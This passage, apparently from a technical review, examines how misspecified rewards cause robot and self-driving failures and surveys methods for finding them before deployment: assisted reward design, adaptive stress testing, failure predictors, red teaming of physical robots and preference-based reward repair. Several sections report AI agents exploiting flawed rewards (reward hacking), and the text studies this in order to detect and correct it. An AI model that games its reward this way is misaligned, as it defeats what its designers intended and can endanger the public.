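A recent accident with a delivery robot points more clearly to a perception error. On 26 October 2026, a robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and the bus hit the robot. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light*. Starship said the robot misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. It rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. If Starship is right, a larger penalty for crossing on red would not have prevented the crossing,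 because the software did not register the light as red.

### What an investigator would need to see

Unlike failures in a simulator, these incidents endangered the public. One woman was seriously injured, and in Austin a Waymo car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The incidents also led companies to recall vehicles and suspend services. But the public record gives little basis for attributing any of them to a reward. Waymo left the recall form's field for describing the cause blank in all three of its reports. In the Cruise recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the entry is "NR". Both companies gave partial explanations elsewhere in their reports.

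An investigator would need at least four things:

1. the reward, cost function or rules in force at the time, including any weights;
2. a log of what the software detected and predicted, and how certain it was;
3. the actions it considered and the score it gave each one;
4. a record of the environments in which the company had tested that version.

With the first three, the investigator could correct the errors in the log and run the planner again. If the planner now chooses a safe action, a perception or prediction error contributed to the incident. If it still chooses a harmful one, the scores help to show why. The objective is wrong if the harmful action scores higher than a safe one, and the search failed if a safe action would have scored higher but the planner never considered it.

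A trained policy may choose actions without calculating any scores. The investigator would then need the training reward to check whether the harmful behaviour scores higher than the intended one, as Jueng did with the pit and the goal.

Rerunning only the original incident can miss a bad objective. If an investigator corrected the Waymo software's prediction that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, the car would probably stay stopped, and the prediction would look like the whole cause. The investigator should also test a scene in which the car really is blocking a bus that still has its stop arm out, since Texas law requires the car to stay stopped there too. If the recalled software drove on despite predicting correctly, its objective was also wrong.

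The testing record would show whether the company had tested such a scene. If the car had driven on in that test, the company would have known about the fault before release, and the later incidents would not have come from an unforeseen environment.

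## Trials of methods that look for edge cases before deployment

A misspecified reward may do no visible harm until the robot meets certain environments, so a program that searches for them during development should expose the fault sooner. Researchers have tested several such programs. Some have the designer look at an unfamiliar environment, while others search for a failure that an engineer has defined in advance. The trials in simulation went well, but those on physical robots tested for weaknesses other than a wrong reward.

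### Proposing environments to the designer

Assisted Reward Design, the method of He and Dragan, picks new environments for the designer to check. Like inverse reward design, it treats a reward that the designer writes as evidence about the true reward. Inverse reward design uses the remaining uncertainty to make the robot cautious, whereas this method uses it to choose the next question for the designer. It works as follows:

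1. The program starts with a wide range of possible true rewards, all equally likely.
2. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in one or more starting environments.
3. The program updates the probability of each possible true reward. A candidate gains probability if the designer's reward produces behaviour that the candidate would score highly.
4. The program draws 500 rewards from the updated range and 64 environments from a generator, and plans the robot's best behaviour for every reward in every environment.
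5. For each environment, it estimates how much the designer's response would narrow the range of plausible rewards. It proposes the environment with the largest expected narrowing.
6. The designer watches what the robot does there and revises the reward, and the program returns to step 3.

Step 3 uses the same model of the designer as inverse reward design, but adds up the candidate's scores over several environments.

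The program measures uncertainty in step 5 by entropy, H, which is 2 bits when four possibilities are equally likely and 1 bit when two are. The value of an environment is the expected drop:

gain = H(now) − E[H(after the designer responds)]

Suppose the designer of the campus delivery robot has set a grass penalty of 3 points per metre, but given the evidence so far, the true penalty is equally likely to be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The program can propose one of four lawns. For simplicity, assume the designer's response always reveals which route the robot should take.

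| Time the shortcut saves per metre of grass | Penalties under which the robot should cross | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | None | 0 bits |
| 4 seconds | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| 6 seconds | 3 and 5 | 1 bit |
| 10 seconds | All four | 0 bits |

The program proposes the lawn that saves 6 seconds per metre, because either response rules out two of the four penalties. If the true penalty is 7, this lawn is also an edge case, since a robot with a penalty of 3 will drive across the grass. The program can find edge cases without a definition of failure because informative environments are often edge cases. The plausible rewards lead to different behaviour there, so the designer's current reward has a good chance of being wrong.

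To simplify the calculation, He and Dragan have the program look only one question ahead and assume that the designer will respond with the true reward. The designer can write one reward for all the environments so far or a separate reward for the new one. Earlier work by Ratner and colleagues found separate rewards easier to write. If the designer adds a feature, the program recalculates the probabilities from all the earlier rewards, using the longer list of features.

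### The merging task

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway. Two other vehicles drove at constant speed, and two traffic cones stood on the road. The reward had six weighted features: deviation from a target speed, steering and acceleration effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to cones, and driving beyond the edge of the road. The environments differed only in where the vehicles and cones started. There were about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments.

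The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One picked the next environment at random, and the other picked the most difficult, meaning the most crowded.

In the first experiment, a program with a known true reward played the designer and responded with imperfect proxies over nine rounds. The researchers measured regret in 500 deployment environments. Assisted Reward Design had significantly lower regret than either alternative, whether the simulated designer wrote one reward for all environments or a separate one each time. It also did better than a car that took the designer's latest reward literally. The test was fairly favourable because the simulated designer made choices according to the method's model of designers, although with a higher error rate than in that model.

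The proposed environments also had higher regret than the deployment average, which confirms that the method was finding edge cases, such as the nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed.

In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution wrote the rewards. They had ten minutes to get used to the features and then worked through four rounds with each method. Over three random seeds, this produced a total of 36 designs. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers judged the resulting behaviour by seven criteria:

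- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- braking, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another vehicle
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging.

On average, rewards designed with the assisted method broke these criteria least often in the deployment environments. The experts also rated the car's behavior in each proposed environment under their current reward, and they found more to object to in the environments chosen by the assisted method than in the most difficult ones.

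Some of the behaviour they rated worst did not break any of the seven criteria. In three of the examples He and Dragan show, the car narrowly avoids a collision. Tailgating would pass all seven tests too. A program that searched for violations would not have singled out these environments. The researchers could add a criterion for near misses, but they would first have to realise they needed one. The criteria can also be too strict. Hard braking counts as a violation even when the driver has just seen an accident ahead.

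### What the program cannot propose

The program can propose only environments that its generator can produce. In the merging task, the deployment environments came from a narrower version of the generator used in development, so the experiment tested how well the method chooses among familiar kinds of road, not whether it can find a kind of environment that nobody foresaw. For example, none of the generated roads was wet, so the program could not have prompted the designer to consider how the car should drive in the rain. He and Dragan acknowledge that a robot can still fail in unanticipated ways if its deployment environments differ drastically from those available in development.

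The program can miss rare faults even in environments the generator can produce. Suppose a fault shows in 1 environment in 1,000, and the program always proposes such an environment when it is among the 64 candidates in each round. Over nine rounds, the program has a 44 per cent chance of finding the fault, compared with 0.9 per cent for a designer who looks at nine random environments. The method can therefore reveal faults much earlier, but finding nothing is still weak evidence that no such fault exists.

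Planning takes most of the computing time. With 500 rewards and 64 environments, each proposal requires 32,000 plans. Because the simulated car has simple physics, the researchers could solve hundreds of planning problems at once, at about 158 per second, and a proposal took four minutes. Solving the problems one at a time, at the speed they report, would take about three and a half hours. A robot that learns its policy by trial and error would need a separate training run for each plan. If each run took an hour on one computer, a proposal would take more than three and a half years. He and Dragan call the direct approach intractable for such robots and leave open how to make it efficient.

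The designer must also recognise bad behaviour when it appears. If the simulator does not model skidding, a delivery robot that takes the wet corridor looks as though it has found a good shortcut.

### Searching for a failure defined in advance

Other methods define a failure, such as a collision, and search for circumstances that cause it. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls parts of the simulation that an engineer could not control on a real road, such as pedestrians' movements and errors in the car's sensors. The program learns to cause a failure through the most likely events it can find.

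*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The testing program received 0 points for a collision and lost at least 10,000 if the run ended without one. It also lost a few points at each step for movements or sensor errors that were unlikely under the researchers' model of pedestrians. The program therefore scored highest when it found the most probable collision.

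The program found collisions in all three scenarios, using between 800,000 and 1 million simulation steps in each. An older search method needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion. But only one scenario exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. In the other two, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and learned nothing about how to improve the car. They traced this to their definition of failure, which counted any collision, whoever was at fault.

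*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. The researchers defined failure as the lead car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the two cars coming within half a metre of each other. The search returned 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian had approached the car, typically after the car had stopped well before the crossing. The testing program's own reward was misspecified, because the researchers wanted a variety of useful failures but had rewarded any failure.

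Researchers tried two corrections to the search. The first added a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the next 25 failures, but in four the lead car braked too little, and in six the second car followed too closely. The second correction counted a collision only if the car had violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules. In most of the collisions found this way, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, it failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. The cars in both studies followed a fixed driving formula and had no reward, so these trials show that the search can find failures but not that it can find misspecified rewards.

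### Learning where a robot is likely to fail

Some failures are so rare that a search has almost no examples to guide it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. An engineer would have to run more than 300,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall, more than the number of attempts the humanoid needed for training.

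Their solution uses records from earlier in training, when the robot failed more often. A neural network trained on these records predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial posture. The tester then draws many starting conditions, runs the finished robot from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the robot fails. The researchers also tested the method on a simulated racing car. The table gives the median results across five trained agents.

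| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | Hitting a wall | Falling |
| Attempts to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The median reduction in attempts was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The predictor also helps estimate how often failures occur. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, took 15,000 attempts with the predictor and 510,000 without it.

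Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker versions of a robot fail in ways related to how the finished version fails, and they acknowledge that the method is insufficient when this is false. The assumption may often be false for reward hacking, since more capable agents in experiments by Pan and colleagues exploited flawed rewards that weaker agents had not. If no early version of a traffic controller blocked the ramp, records from those versions would not help a predictor recognise the conditions in which the finished version blocks it.

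Their experiments did not test misspecified rewards either. The car was rewarded for making progress without crashing and the humanoid for standing without falling, so both rewards already discouraged the failures the researchers were looking for. The failures came from imperfect learning. The search also stayed within the range of starting conditions used to define the task, so it finds rare cases in a known setting faster but does not discover new settings.

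### Red teaming on physical robots

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the shapes of the objects a robot handles. A person or a vision-language model picks points on an object's surface, and a program moves them to make many slightly different shapes. The program tests the robot on each shape in simulation, keeps the shapes that cause the most failures, and varies those further. In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, the worst shapes reduced the success rate by an average of 76 per cent of its original value.

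The researchers then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on physical arms. One arm had to insert a USB plug, with 40 trials for each reshaped plug. Two other tests involved grasping, with 20 trials for each reshaped object.

| Object | Success with original shape | Success with reshaped object | After retraining on that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
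| USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

Retraining entirely in simulation restored most of the lost performance on the real arm, which is good evidence that a simulated search can find failures that matter on a physical robot. But the failures probably did not come from a wrong reward, because further practice on the new shapes was enough to correct them. Goel and colleagues note that their method does not explain why a failure occurs.

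In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of physical tests from edited photographs, because physical tests take time to set up. An image model alters pictures from the robot's cameras, for instance by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table. A second program compares how the robot's own neural network represents each edited picture with how it represents familiar ones, and flags those that are too different. The share of pictures flagged is the predicted failure rate.

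The researchers chose 12 changes and checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a physical arm. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Some effects would have been hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where that policy was predicted to do worst. After further training on these, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

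These policies learned by copying demonstrations, so they had no reward to misspecify. The method would also miss many reward faults, because it predicts failure from unfamiliar pictures, and a reward can fail in a familiar-looking scene, such as the delivery robot's small lawn. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their method also misses any change the camera cannot see, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

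The results of a search in simulation also depend on the simulator. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which describes a system for testing robot policies before deployment, reports that the same trained policy was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another. Testing only in the first would have revealed few failures.

### When the definition of failure has the same gap

Anyone who defines failure in advance may forget the same thing the reward omits. Suppose the delivery robot's designer searches for collisions and late deliveries. A robot that takes the wet corridor arrives early and hits nothing, so the search finds no failure, however many corridors it tries. Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, so a search for collisions might have missed that behaviour too.

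A definition of failure is often easier to write than a reward, because it does not have to weigh one outcome against another. An engineer who cannot say how many metres of progress would offset a crash can still say that the car must not crash. A search for collisions could therefore expose a driving reward with too small a crash penalty, like the one in CARLA that failed the sanity check by Knox and colleagues. These searches are more useful for finding a badly weighted feature than one that the designer never considered.

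He and Dragan avoid this problem by having a person judge the behaviour. A person can object to something, such as a near miss, that appears in neither the reward nor any list of failures. But people tire, and they can watch far fewer runs than a program can score. An engineer could combine the approaches by searching automatically for known failures and having the designer review only the environments where the plausible rewards disagree. None of these trials tested that combination.

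### Correcting a reward from comparisons

Once someone has seen a failure, the designer still has to change the reward without causing another failure elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this step with a method called preference-based reward repair. It keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

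The correction starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current repaired reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as the robot's previous software. A person compares runs from the two policies and says which is better. The program then adjusts the correction to fit these answers.

The method assumes that people sometimes prefer the worse of two runs, but less often when the difference in value is large. If run A is worth d points more than run B, a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This is 73 per cent for a difference of 1 point and 95 per cent for a difference of 3.

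Many corrections could fit the same answers. Suppose the delivery robot can take a wet corridor, a dry path or a road, and the reference policy always takes the road.

| Route | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Wet corridor | −15 | −45 |
| Dry path | −17 | −17 |
| Road | −20 | −20 |

The robot takes the corridor, and a person prefers the reference policy's trip along the road. The program could match this preference by raising the road's score to −14, but then the robot would take the road and never try the dry path, which is better. If the program instead lowered the corridor's score to −21, the robot would take the dry path in the next round. The method therefore favours lowering the score of the run that the person disliked. It also discourages changing the scores of runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both tendencies weaken as the program collects more comparisons.

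This can still leave the robot with a second-best route. Suppose there is also a nine-second route over 3 metres of artificial turf, which the robot's sensor registers as grass. The route's proxy score is −9 − 3 × 3 = −18, although its true score is −9. After the first correction, the robot takes the dry path. The person prefers this to the road and the proxy also scores it higher, so the program makes no further correction and the robot never tries the turf. The researchers give an abstract example of the same problem. They also prove that once a round of corrections leaves the robot's policy unchanged, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons contain no errors and cover every run that either policy might produce.

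The researchers tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and blood glucose simulators and a harder version of the tomato gridworld. They compared it with several alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons and penalising behaviour that departs from the reference policy. After two rounds of correction, the repaired rewards produced clearly better policies than every alternative in three of the four environments, and matched the best alternative in traffic. The final policies were better than the reference policy in all four. The method also did well when the researchers replaced the reference policy with an untrained one. They used only three training runs per method.

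In the glucose simulator, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The repair had removed the errors that earlier policies exploited, but with further training the policy apparently learned to exploit others.

A program made the comparisons in these experiments, using the true reward with random errors, because labels from human experts would have been too expensive. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic simulator and the gridworld, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. If each comparison took a person 30 seconds, one round would take about 3 hours for traffic and 52 hours for the pandemic. The comparisons involve far fewer separate runs, 38 per round for traffic and 158 for the pandemic, so a person who could reliably rank whole runs might need much less time. But long runs are harder to judge than short clips, and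 people may make systematic errors that the simulated labels did not include.

Preference-based repair also does not look for new environments. It can correct the penalty for wet floors only if the training environment includes a wet floor. When a fault can already occur in the training environment, retraining after each correction helps reveal the next exploit before release.

### How much earlier, and on which robots

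None of these trials followed a development team to see whether the team found faults in its own reward sooner or had fewer failures after release. The expert study by He and Dragan comes closest, because people wrote the rewards and made their own mistakes. It suggests that a program can reveal reward faults earlier within a known range of environments, but it tested only one simplified driving task.

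The 3,100-fold saving that Uesato and colleagues report is much larger than any shown for the assisted method, but it applies to a failure that the researchers could name and that the reward already discouraged. Adaptive stress testing can similarly find a known type of failure sooner, provided that the engineer can exclude failures that are not the robot's fault. Preference-based repair has been shown to reduce the number of comparisons needed to correct a reward, but not the time needed to discover that the reward is wrong.

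Of the methods described here, only the red teaming methods of Goel and colleagues and of Majumdar and colleagues were tried on physical robots, and neither trial tested a misspecified reward. The closest evidence from a physical robot comes from Luo and colleagues, whose check produced a warning on video from a real arm. However, that check confirmed a suspected fault in the reward and did not have to find an unforeseen environment.
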